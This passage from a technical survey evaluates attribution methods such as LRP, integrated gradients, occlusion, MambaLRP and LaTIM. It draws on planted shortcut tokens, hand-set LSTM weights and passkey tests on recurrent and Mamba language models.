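The accuracy checks show that the shortcut tokens are enough to determine the prediction. Bastings and colleagues also tried test sets in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar. So it is reasonable to expect the tokens together to outweigh the rest of the text. But the checks don't show how much relevance each of the two tokens should get.

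Suppose a positive sentence has a score of −2 for the negative class. Adding either "zeroa" or "onea" alone leaves the score at −2, but adding both in the right order raises it to 5. Occlusion gives each token a relevance of 7, because removing either one returns the score to −2. The Shapley–Shubik method, applied to the two tokens, gives each 3.5. Both answers are defensible, as with the min(x₁, x₂) example.

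A very uneven division of relevance between the two tokens could also be defensible. If an LSTM used the second token only to open a gate, LRP with the signal-take-all rule could miss that token and score only 0.5 on precision. The token-in-context shortcut would therefore be a good test of that rule's main weakness, although LRP would also need a rule for this LSTM's attention layer.

Sippy and colleagues acknowledge that a planted rule identifies the important words but not their relative importance. Precision at k has the same limit. If every other word scores below 1, it rates relevance scores of 3.5 and 3.5 for the two planted tokens the same as scores of 6 and 1. But if "charming" scores 1.2, precision for the second pair drops from 1 to .50, even if those scores accurately describe a network that relies mostly on one token. The gradient's precision of about .50 on the LSTM may therefore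 partly reflect how the LSTM uses the tokens.

### From planted tokens to ordinary sentences

Madsen and colleagues object that a network may behave very differently on texts with planted shortcuts than on texts without them. In their view, the test shows only whether a method can detect a known shortcut. They still consider it more valid than the other tests they discuss alongside it, which include purely synthetic tasks and comparisons between explanation methods.

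The objection seems right, especially for single tokens. A planted token is rare and determines the prediction by itself. A program that ranked words by their rarity in ordinary English would find it almost every time without examining the network. In a sentence like "it never fails to engage us", the evidence is spread over common words that affect one another, so a method that easily finds "#0" may still get "never" wrong. Failures are more informative than successes, because a method that misses two tokens that determine the prediction is hard to trust when the evidence is weaker.

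Precision at k also covers only texts in which the shortcut determines the label, so it can't reveal false alarms. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) found false alarms with images. The researchers trained networks to rely on planted signals, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Relevance maps could confirm that a network used a visible tag if someone already suspected this and had images containing the tag. But the maps sometimes highlighted the signal in networks that didn't rely on it. If the images contained no planted signal, the maps couldn't reliably distinguish a network that relied on one from a normal network.

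One way to look for unknown shortcuts is to combine explanations from a whole dataset. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) groups texts by which words have high relevance in them. On SST2 with a planted two-token rule, one group contained all the texts with the shortcut and no others. This is encouraging, but the rule again used artificial tokens, which are easier to separate than ordinary words.

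Later tests use more natural words. *GECOBench* (2024) provides gender-controlled texts in which the relevant words are known. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens criticise earlier studies, including the one by Bastings and colleagues, for testing only extreme shortcuts. They planted actors' names in IMDB reviews, one name for each class, and trained the Transformer GPT-2 on them. Although the names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, replacing the original actor in a test review with the one linked to the opposite class lowered accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points.

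Eshuijs and colleagues then compared the relevance of the planted names with that of random names. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients did, which agrees with the BERT results. A new method that traces the output of individual attention heads did about as well as LIME or better, depending on the measure. They didn't test any recurrent network or the gradient's length, which was the best method for BERT.

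In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) look for shortcuts without using relevance scores. A language model proposes patterns that might predict the label, such as the presence of a negation. Another model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern while keeping their meaning, and the researchers measure how the classifier's prediction changes. Of ten patterns linked to a label in a dataset of sentence pairs, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. A similar edit could help settle whether the newsgroup network relied on the name "Kolstad".

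## Networks with weights set by hand

A planted shortcut shows which tokens a network relies on, but not how the network processes them. Hao removed this uncertainty by setting every weight of four small LSTMs by hand, so that each solves a simple task perfectly by a known procedure. The inputs are strings of letters or brackets, with each symbol encoded as a one-hot vector.

### Three tasks and four networks

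The counting task is to determine whether a string contains more a's than b's. Every symbol counts equally, so Hao expects relevance scores of about the same size, positive for a's and negative for b's.

The subsequence task is to decide whether a string of a's, b's, c's and d's contains ab, bc, cd or dc, with the two letters in that order but not necessarily side by side. The string "acb" passes because an a comes before a b. Only symbols that belong to such a subsequence should get a non-zero score.

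In the bracket task, the network must output the next closing bracket. After "[([]", the correct output is ")" because the round bracket is the last one still open. That open bracket should get the largest relevance score.

The counting network has one memory cell and keeps all its gates at σ(50), which is effectively 1. Each *a* adds v to the cell and each *b* subtracts v, where v = tanh(u) and u is a constant that Hao chose.

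A similar network with seven cells solves the subsequence task. Four cells count the a's, b's, c's and d's, and the other three count the b's, c's and d's that complete a subsequence. An input gate lets a b into its subsequence counter only if an a has already occurred. After "aaabbc", the cells hold 3v, 2v, v, 0, 2v, v and 0, and the score for "yes" is the sum of the tanh of the last three values.

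Hao built a second network for the subsequence task. It simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves to the next state according to the symbol it reads. The network has one unit for each combination of a state and the most recently read symbol, and only one unit is active at a time. The forget gates erase the memory at every step, and the previous state affects the next step only through the input gates, which select the unit that becomes active.

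The bracket network keeps the open brackets on a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. It stores "(" as a positive number and "[" as a negative one. When a bracket closes, the network finds the new top item by adding up the stored items with weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on from the bottom. The top item outweighs all those below it together, so it determines the sign of the sum.

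### The counting network on "aaabb"

For the counting task, u is 0.5 and v is about 0.46. As the network reads "aaabb", its cell holds v, 2v, 3v, 2v and v, or 0.46, 0.92, 1.39, 0.92 and 0.46. The score for "yes" is tanh(0.46), or 0.43, and the score for "no" is always a little over 0.2, so the answer is "yes".

Hao tested occlusion, the gradient, Gradient×Input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and LRP with the signal-take-all rule. The published heatmaps show only colours, but the network is simple enough to calculate the numbers from its weights:

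| Method | Each a | Each b |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.43 | −0.30 |
| Gradient, signed sum | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | −0.43 |
| LRP | 0.43 | −0.43 |

Occlusion is uneven because tanh flattens out. Removing an "a" lowers the cell to 0 and reduces the score by 0.43, while removing a "b" raises the cell to 0.92 and increases the score by only 0.30. The gradient fails completely because the derivatives for the "a" and "b" entries are equal and opposite at every step, so they cancel when Hao adds them.

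LRP gives the expected scores here, but not for "aabbb". The cell is back at zero after the first four symbols of that string, so its old content gets no share of the relevance and the last b gets the whole score of −0.43.

### Two networks with the same answers

On the subsequence task, the two networks classify every string the same way, but their heatmaps are very different. In "abcab", every symbol belongs to a subsequence. LRP marks both b's and the c for the counter network, but only the last b for the finite-state network.

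The counter network confirms that signal-take-all can miss a symbol that acts only through a gate. According to the appendix of Hao's paper, the a in "acb" adds nothing to the three counters that determine the score. It raises the count of a's, which opens the input gate for the b. LRP therefore gives the a zero, although the network would reject the string without it. The numbers for "acb" (with u at 0.7, as in Hao's experiments) are:

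| Method | a | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.24 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.49 | 0 | 0.04 |
| LRP | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |

Integrated gradients and LRP divide relevance between the a and the b in nearly opposite ways. Integrated gradients follows a path from the zero baseline to the real input, and the gate stays closed for most of it. When the gate opens, the score jumps, and the method attributes that jump to the a. The b receives relevance only over the short remainder of the path.

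In the finite-state network, the final memory contains only what the network wrote when it read the last symbol. LRP, the gradient and Gradient×Input therefore mark only the last symbol, at least when the target is the predicted class. Occlusion fails differently, because a vector of zeros returns this network to its starting state and erases everything it has stored. If Hao replaces the c in "acb" with zeros, the network processes the final b as if it were the whole string and rejects it, so the c gets a high score. Deleting the c instead would leave "ab", which the network accepts. The error arises because the zero vector isn't a symbol in the network's alphabet.

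LRP is the only method that works on the bracket network. It finds the matching bracket whenever there is one, and also gives smaller scores to other open brackets, with the opposite sign for those of the opposite type. These smaller scores arise because the lower brackets enter the weighted sum used to determine the new top item of the stack, although they can't change the sum's sign. For example, if the stack holds "[", "(" and "[" from bottom to top, the terms are −1, 2 and −4, which add up to −3. In the first step back, LRP gives the three brackets 0.33, −0.67 and 1.33 of the relevance.

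The three gradient methods score every bracket zero because the weights push tanh far into its flat region. For integrated gradients, this must be partly a numerical failure, since its exact scores can't all be zero when there is a bracket to close. The sample points probably missed the narrow stretch near the baseline where the output changes.

### Deletion with a known optimum

Hao also ran a deletion test on 100 random strings that pass the subsequence task. It removes the symbol with the highest score, recomputes the scores and repeats until no subsequence is left. The result is the mean percentage of symbols removed per string, so lower is better. Any string of these letters is a valid input, so the test avoids the ungrammatical inputs that deleting words from sentences can create.

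| Method | Counter network | Finite-state network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient×Input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Random | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Gradient, signed sum | 97.8 | 96.0 |

LRP scores 64.3 on the counter network, far better than chance, even though it misses the first symbol of a subsequence. Removing the second symbol also destroys the subsequence, so the omission barely affects the score. The deletion results for sentiment networks could hide the same kind of error.

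Occlusion is the only method that does well on the finite-state network. Ju and colleagues would expect this, since the test is so similar to occlusion. But the similarity doesn't guarantee that occlusion does best. Integrated gradients does better on the counter network, where occlusion gives both a's in "aacb" a score of about zero because either one is enough to open the gate.

### Saturated gates and flat curves

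Hao tested whether saturated gates (those very close to 0 or 1) cause LRP's blank scores, using 1,000 random strings for the counting task. Each string has at least one opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's. Hao set the gates to σ(m) and varied m:

| m | Gate value | Mean cell value when a's and b's balance | Accuracy | Strings with blank LRP scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | −0.00874 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
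| 6 | 0.998 | −0.00132 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 7 | 0.999 | −0.000491 | 100% | 22.0% |
| 8 | 1.000 | −0.000181 | 100% | 42.1% |
| 10 | 1.000 | −0.0000246 | 100% | 92.3% |
| 12 | 1.000 | −0.00000333 | 100% | 99.8% |

LRP's stabiliser, which Hao set to 0.001, probably explains most of this. LRP multiplies the relevance by c, the small cell value at the balance point, and then, one step further back, divides it by c plus the stabiliser (with the sign of c). The two operations nearly cancel if c is much larger than the stabiliser. With the mean value of c, the earlier symbols receive about 57% of the relevance they should at m = 6, but only 0.3% at m = 12. The blank scores are therefore a numerical problem that a smaller stabiliser would reduce, whereas the missing a in "acb" follows from the rule itself.

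Hao also varied u in the subsequence counter network and explained its answer for "accb". At u = 8, Gradient×Input was zero everywhere because the slope of tanh at 8 is about 0.0000005. Integrated gradients still gave non-zero scores at u = 64, but its heatmaps for u = 8, 16 and 64 differed even though the networks are almost identical. The implementation invariance axiom, from Sundararajan and colleagues, requires that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. Hao concludes that it fails in practice.

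That conclusion criticizes the method too harshly. This network first multiplies every input by u, so raising u from 8 to 64 only changes how early the output rises along the path from the baseline. The exact integral assigns about 0.50 to the a and about 0.27 to the b in both cases. The differences Hao saw must come from approximating the integral with too few points, which a user can check by adding more.

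### Are the expected heatmaps the right standard?

Hao derives the expected heatmaps from the tasks, so they are the same for both subsequence networks, even though the networks work differently. This is reasonable if relevance should show how the answer depends on the symbols, but the correct heatmaps may differ if relevance should show how each network computes the answer.

In the finite-state network, LRP marks only the last symbol of every string. In "aba" it marks the final a, even though the network had already reached an accepting state after "ab". This could be defended on the grounds that the last symbol supplies the signal that reaches the output, but a reader would learn nothing about why the network accepted the string, so it seems right to count this as a failure.

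The correct attribution for "acb" is less clear, because the a and the b affect the output only when both are present. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, since the methods measure different things. LRP assigns 0 to the a and 0.53 to the b, which measures what the b added once the gate was open. Shapley values would give the a and the b 0.27 each. In game theory, this is a unanimity game, in which a group earns its payoff only if every member takes part. Each member must get the same amount if the shares have to add up to the payoff and members with identical roles have to get equal shares. These requirements are Shapley axioms and don't follow from the network's weights.

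Knowing all the weights therefore isn't enough to determine a unique set of relevance scores. Hao's standard mostly avoids this difficulty because, on the subsequence task, it specifies only which scores should be zero. Occlusion, Gradient×Input and integrated gradients all pass on "acb", though their scores are quite different. LRP fails, which matters in practice because a reader who sees a zero for the "a" will assume that it made no difference.

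Explanations of a network's internal workings have a similar problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched it exhaustively for parts that compute the function on their own. Many parts did so perfectly, and a single part could have several valid interpretations. Two different algorithms also each matched the network's internal states perfectly.

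### Hand-set weights and trained weights

Hand-built networks may also differ from trained ones. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built an LSTM with three units that recognises strings of n a's followed by n b's, for any n. They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The best one was trained on strings up to n = 21 and first failed at n = 73. One of its cells had learned to count, but the count drifted.

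Ordinary training is unlikely to find the hand-built solution. Lan and colleagues measured a training loss, including a mild penalty on squared weights, of at least 37,200 near the hand-built network and 42 near the best trained one. The gap arises because saturating the gates requires very large weights. Hao's networks rely on similarly large weights.

LSTMs do seem to learn counting naturally. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) reports that trained LSTMs use individual memory cells as counters, though slightly imprecise ones. The finite-state network is much harder to find in practice. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, recorded the gates of LSTMs trained to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. Several forget gates stayed above 0.9 almost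 all the time, as a counter requires. None stayed consistently below 0.1, as every forget gate does in Hao's finite-state network. In the first layer, most gates were rarely near 0 or 1.

The worst heatmaps in Hao's study thus come from the least realistic network. The gap in signal-take-all, however, can also occur in trained LSTMs. It requires only that one symbol open a gate for a later one, which LSTMs can learn to do without extreme weights, as the reward predictor with the moneybag did.

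*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a Transformer. *InterpBench* (2024) argues that such networks are too unrealistic for tuning evaluation methods. As a compromise, it provides Transformers trained to contain a known mechanism while keeping weights similar to those of ordinary networks. Both projects test methods that look for mechanisms inside a network, rather than methods that assign relevance scores to words.

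Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, stayed closer to Hao's tasks but trained their networks. They trained a small LSTM to distinguish correct strings from slightly corrupted ones until it made no errors on the training or test data. This is good evidence of which rule the network follows, but not of how it follows it. They also scored pairs of symbols instead of single symbols, which avoids having to divide the credit between an a and a b.

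In one language the first two symbols must be identical, and in the other, round and square brackets must match. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) had earlier found that recurrent networks failed to learn the bracket language, but Jumelet and Zuidema limited strings to 20 symbols. For each symbol, they checked how highly an explanation method ranked its true partner among all the other symbols. A score of 1 means the partner always came first, and a random ranking scores about 0.5.

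| Method for scoring pairs | Identical symbols, zero baseline | Identical symbols, best sampled baseline | Brackets, zero baseline | Brackets, swapped types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both symbols | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.555 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.591 | 0.837 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.466 | 0.528 |

The Shapley interaction index extends Shapley values to pairs, and integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients twice. Archipelago keeps a group of symbols, replaces the rest and measures the output. Every method did better with real symbols as replacements than with zeros, which fits the problems zero vectors caused in Hao's finite-state network. In the last column, each bracket's replacement is the same kind of bracket in the other shape.

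The advantage did not carry over to English. Jumelet and Zuidema applied the methods to RoBERTa, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, and checked whether each word's strongest partner was the word it depends on grammatically. Removing both words and filling the gaps with samples from real text scored 0.491, no better than chance, although the same approach had scored 0.938 on brackets. Filling the gaps with zeros scored 0.702. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that results on formal languages may not predict how a method performs on natural language, or that RoBERTa may rely less on grammatical dependencies than they expected.

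## Mamba and later recurrent language models

Transformers have replaced LSTMs in most language models, but recurrence has returned in new forms. The computation needed for standard attention grows with the square of a text's length, while that for a recurrent layer grows in proportion to the length. Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, a recurrent design, in 2023. Others include RWKV, Griffin and xLSTM, an extension of the LSTM that Hochreiter helped develop.

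Many newer models are hybrids, which combine recurrent layers with attention. On 30 November 2026, *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) announced five open hybrid models from the research institute Ai2, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 had also presented Olmo Hybrid in October at COLM, a conference on language models. Most work on explaining the newer recurrent models has so far dealt with Mamba.

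### The state-space update

The central part of a Mamba layer updates a state h_t at every word and computes an output y_t from it:

h_t = A_t·h_(t−1) + B_t·x_t

y_t = C_t·h_t

A_t sets how much of the old state remains, B_t sets how the current input x_t enters the state, and C_t sets what the layer reads out. They correspond roughly to the forget, input and output gates of an LSTM. Earlier state-space models used the same coefficients for every word. Mamba computes them from x_t, so it can store one word and ignore the next.

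An LSTM computes its forget and input gates separately, but in Mamba A_t and B_t share a step size Δ_t that depends on the word. A_t is exp(Δ_t·A), where A is a learned negative number, and B_t is Δ_t times another quantity computed from the word. A larger step size therefore erases more of the old state and gives the new input more weight. If A is −1, for example, a step size of 0.1 keeps about 90% of the old state and multiplies the new input by 0.1, while a step size of 2.3 keeps about 10% and multiplies the new input by 2.3.

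LSTM gates also depend on the network's previous output, while Mamba's coefficients depend only on the layer's current input. The update contains no tanh either, so the output is exactly a sum with one term per word:

y_t = Σ_j C_t·(A_t·A_(t−1)·…·A_(j+1))·B_j·x_j

The LSTM's memory cell is a similar sum, but "never" can change its gates when the network reads "fails". Within one Mamba layer, a word can affect the coefficients of only the next few words, through a short convolution that mixes neighbouring inputs before the update. But a 370-million-parameter Mamba model has 48 layers, and in the upper ones the vector at "fails" already contains information about "never". The sum therefore doesn't give the ground truth for the whole Mamba model or for an LSTM.

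### Three places where relevance doesn't balance

In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to Mamba. They started from Gradient×Input and looked for steps where the total relevance changes during the backward pass. They found three and proposed a rule for each.

The activation function SiLU is one part of Mamba where Gradient×Input can assign relevance with the wrong sign. SiLU multiplies its input by a sigmoid, x·σ(x). At x = −2 the output is −0.24 and the slope is −0.09, so Gradient×Input assigns the input a relevance of +0.18, although the output is negative. MambaLRP treats σ(x) as a constant, so the input receives −0.24, the same as the output.

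The state update also breaks conservation, because A_t, B_t and C_t depend on the words. The gradient contains an extra term for how a word changes these coefficients, and MambaLRP removes it by treating them as constants. The signal-take-all rule does the same with the gates of an LSTM, so both rules miss the effect a word has by changing the coefficients or gates. For example, a word that only lowers A_t, and so erases what earlier words stored, gets no relevance from MambaLRP's rule for the update, because MambaLRP drops the term that could have captured this effect.

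Finally, each Mamba block multiplies the output of the state-space part by a gate computed from the same input. As with an LSTM's gates, Gradient×Input counts the relevance of the product twice. MambaLRP instead uses the half-half rule, which gives half the relevance to each factor. On LSTMs, that rule did no better than chance in the deletion test and also failed on the arithmetic tasks.

A program marks the chosen quantities as constants and computes Gradient×Input once. With optimised code on the smallest Mamba model, this took about 0.03 seconds per text, compared with 0.97 seconds for integrated gradients with 30 points. The relevance scores nearly add up to the class score, with the biases absorbing the difference. This conservation doesn't guarantee faithfulness, so the method still has to be tested.

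### Deleting words from both ends of the ranking

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed parts of the input in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and recorded the score of the predicted class. With a good method, the score should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so they measured the area between the two curves.

Suppose the class score is 4 for the whole text and 0 with every word removed. With half the words removed, the score is 1 if the most relevant words were removed first and 3 if the least relevant were removed first. The areas under the two curves are 1.5 and 2.5, so the result is their difference, 1.0. A random ranking should score about zero.

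They took this two-sided measure from Blücher and colleagues, who wanted to reduce the influence of out-of-distribution inputs. If gaps lowered the class score by the same amount whichever words were missing, both areas would shrink equally and their difference would not change. The correction is only partial, because some gaps may be further out of distribution than others.

The test covered models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on four text datasets. These were the two-class Stanford sentences (SST-2), short biographies labelled by medical occupation, the sentence pairs of SNLI, and tweets labelled by emotion. The results for the 1.4-billion-parameter models were:

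| Method | SST-2 | Biographies | SNLI | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 1.248 | 4.234 | 0.897 | 5.397 |
| LRP without the new rules | 0.961 | 3.456 | 0.656 | 5.199 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.626 | 3.006 | 0.554 | 4.706 |
| Attention rollout | 0.431 | 1.076 | 0.371 | 1.483 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.216 | 1.065 | 0.218 | 2.010 |
| Gradient×Input | −0.106 | −0.634 | −0.039 | −0.409 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.383 | −2.300 | −0.687 | −1.852 |

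Mamba-Attribution and attention rollout treat the coefficients C_t·(A_t·…·A_(j+1))·B_j in the sum above as attention weights. MambaLRP scored highest for all three model sizes on all four datasets. Gradient×Input, one of the two methods that could explain subtraction in a one-unit LSTM, did slightly worse here than expected from a random ranking. This fits the suspicion that its success at subtraction depended on the task being linear.

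The gap between MambaLRP and the two attention-based methods is harder to interpret because those methods never give negative scores. This puts them, like the squared gradient in the LSTM test, at a disadvantage when the least relevant words are removed first.

The results are also in units of the class score, so they can't be compared between models. On the biographies, MambaLRP's result rises from 4.234 to 7.083 with the largest model, but this may only mean that the largest model produces larger class scores. The comparison left out occlusion, which set the top of the scale for the LSTM, so it's unclear how much another method could improve on MambaLRP.

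### Why an equal split works at Mamba's gate

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then removed or replaced individual rules. For the 130-million-parameter model on SST-2 and an image classifier, they obtained:

| Version | SST-2 | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the rule for SiLU | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the rule for the output gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Output gate treated as a constant | 1.577 | 3.592 |
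| Without the rule for the state update | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The rule for the state update matters most by far. It ignores a word's effect on the coefficients, but including that effect through the gradient made the ranking much worse. The effect may still be important, since a gradient may be a bad way to measure it.

Treating the output gate as a constant is the signal-take-all rule again, and here it performs worse than the equal split. Because the state-space branch carries the information from distant words, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't test the opposite choice of treating that branch's output as a constant.

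Signal-take-all also performs worse than the version with no rule for the gate, which is surprising because signal-take-all conserves relevance and that version counts it twice. The equal split must therefore have some advantage other than conservation, probably that both factors pass relevance on to the words.

This conflicts with the results for LSTMs less than it seems to. In an LSTM, the half-half rule applies inside the memory. At each step, the old cell content keeps half of its relevance and the forget gate gets the other half, so after ten steps less than 0.1% remains on the direct path through the cell. MambaLRP splits relevance once per block, outside the recurrence, and uses the equivalent of signal-take-all inside the recurrence.

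Mamba's output gate also differs from an LSTM's gates. An LSTM gate is a sigmoid, whose ratio of output to input can be very large when the input is near zero. Mamba's output gate is a SiLU, for which this ratio is always between 0 and 1. The SiLU's output can fall outside that range, so the gate can carry content as well as control how much passes.

No one has tested the two differences separately, but together they suggest that a rule for products can't be judged without knowing where in the network it is applied. The better of the two rules also varied from one Transformer model to another.

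### A passkey in a long text

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey among repeated filler sentences such as "The grass is green," so the location of the relevant information was known. They asked a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, fine-tuned to follow instructions, to complete "The passkey is". The texts were 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens long, with the passkey placed at one of eleven depths.

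They then checked whether the two tokens that MambaLRP ranked highest included the passkey. They used two because the token just before the answer usually ranked first, and the evidence for the answer second. MambaLRP located the passkey accurately.

This tests the model and the method together. A hit is fairly good evidence that both worked, since it would be unlikely if the model had not used the passkey or MambaLRP had assigned the relevance elsewhere. A miss could result from a failure of either one. The task is also easy for an explanation method, because the passkey stands out from the filler as much as a planted token does from ordinary text.

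An example from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues shows how the two sources of error get mixed up. The text contained the passkey 6300 and also the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300." The model gave the right number, but MambaLRP assigned high relevance to the room number. They conclude that the model was right for the wrong reason, which an ordinary accuracy test would have missed.

They may be correct, but the heatmap would look the same if MambaLRP had marked the wrong one of two identical numbers. Changing the room number to 4100 would help show which one the model used. If the model still answered 6300, it probably didn't need the room number.

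*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) used a harder version of the passkey test, with several named passkeys, and the model had to return one of them. On texts of 1,024 tokens, a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters was right 100% of the time with one passkey, 57.6% with two and 33.1% with four.

The mistakes are useful for testing explanations, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should mark the number the model returned. In one example, the model returned 4612365 instead of 5661907. Pitorro and Treviso's own method, LaTIM, marked both numbers, while the attention-based method also marked words such as "mentioned". Pitorro and Treviso didn't score the methods this way over many texts, which would have been a better test than the one with a single passkey.

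### Copying and translation

LaTIM uses the sum over words directly to map which words affect which. It computes the vector that each word contributes to the output at each position, and one version takes the length of that vector as the relevance.

The decomposition isn't quite exact. The SiLU comes after the convolution has mixed neighbouring words, so LaTIM approximates the SiLU of a sum by the sum of the SiLUs. Pitorro and Treviso also trained a model without this activation, which reduced the error to zero and hardly changed translation quality (83.3 instead of 83.4 on an automatic scale). However, as with training on masked text, the better explanation is of a different network from the original.

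They compared LaTIM with MambaLRP on two tasks. In one, small models with 13 million parameters had to repeat a string of 50 tokens. The explanation should connect each copied token with its source. In the other, a model translated German into English, and the explanation should connect each English word with the German words that human annotators had matched to it. The results for the first version of Mamba were:

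| Method | Copying: area under the curve (higher is better) | Copying: expected pairs found at the top (higher is better) | Translation: alignment error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaTIM, vector length | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Mamba-Attention | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The area under the curve is the probability that an expected pair of tokens ranks above another pair, so MambaLRP does worse than chance on copying. But it ranks about as many expected pairs at the top as the attention-based methods do, so many of the other expected pairs must be near the bottom. This could happen if MambaLRP gave them negative relevance, which is impossible for methods that use the length of a vector as the score.

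The correct answers in Pitorro and Treviso's copying test come partly from the heatmaps, not only from the task itself. After seeing that the models focused on tokens next to the source as well as on the source itself, they counted the neighbours on both sides as correct. The neighbours may be relevant, since a model could use the previous token to find its place in the string, but choosing the answers this way favours methods that produce similar heatmaps. They also took the heatmaps from the layer where the model seemed to do the copying, while MambaLRP is designed to explain the whole model.

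On translation, MambaLRP is far better than the two attention-based methods that beat it on copying, and close to LaTIM's result for its best layer. When LaTIM combines all layers, as MambaLRP does, its error is higher (0.68 compared with 0.50). However, the human alignments only record which words mean the same thing. To choose an English verb, a model may also need the German subject, and a faithful explanation that marked the subject would be penalized.

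### Other architectures and missing tests

In *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024) extended the attention-based approach to RWKV and Griffin. They also included the convolution and the output gate, which the earlier version for Mamba had left out. On school science questions, they restored the most relevant words first and measured how quickly the model recovered its answer. Including the convolution and output gate improved the score from about 0.92 to 0.94 for both Mamba models tested.

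In a similar test on film reviews, the method worked about as well on RWKV as on Mamba and BERT. For Griffin, the paper includes only pictures of the weights. The paper doesn't compare the method with MambaLRP.

Running LRP on a new architecture has become easier. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) define rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, instead of for whole layers. Their program ran on 15 architectures, including Mamba, without architecture-specific code. But they report faithfulness results only for image networks and for the Transformers RoBERTa and Flan-T5.

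Code that runs without errors may still produce wrong relevance scores. For example, Lee and Millan Arias illustrate their approach with a rule that divides the relevance of a sum in proportion to the absolute values of its terms, so it can't show when a term lowered the sum.

Work on images and video has progressed faster than work on text. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) outperformed MambaLRP on images when the evaluation replaced removed pixels with the average colour, but not when it blurred them. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) explains video classifications by tracing the final state back to parts of individual frames in a single forward pass.

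Most of the evidence on the new language models comes from deletion tests and from tasks where the researchers assumed which tokens should matter. Pitorro and Treviso suggest that LaTIM could also work on a layer used in xLSTM, but they didn't try it. Like Rezaei Jafari and colleagues and Zimerman and colleagues, they also didn't test a hybrid language model, where an explanation has to pass through both attention and recurrent layers.

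None of the three teams retrained a model on masked text, planted a shortcut, set a model's weights by hand, or used subject–verb agreement or arithmetic tasks. The most useful of these tests for MambaLRP would probably be a planted shortcut in which one token matters only if another is present. A Mamba model could learn it by letting the first token change A_t or B_t in a later layer, and MambaLRP treats both as constants.
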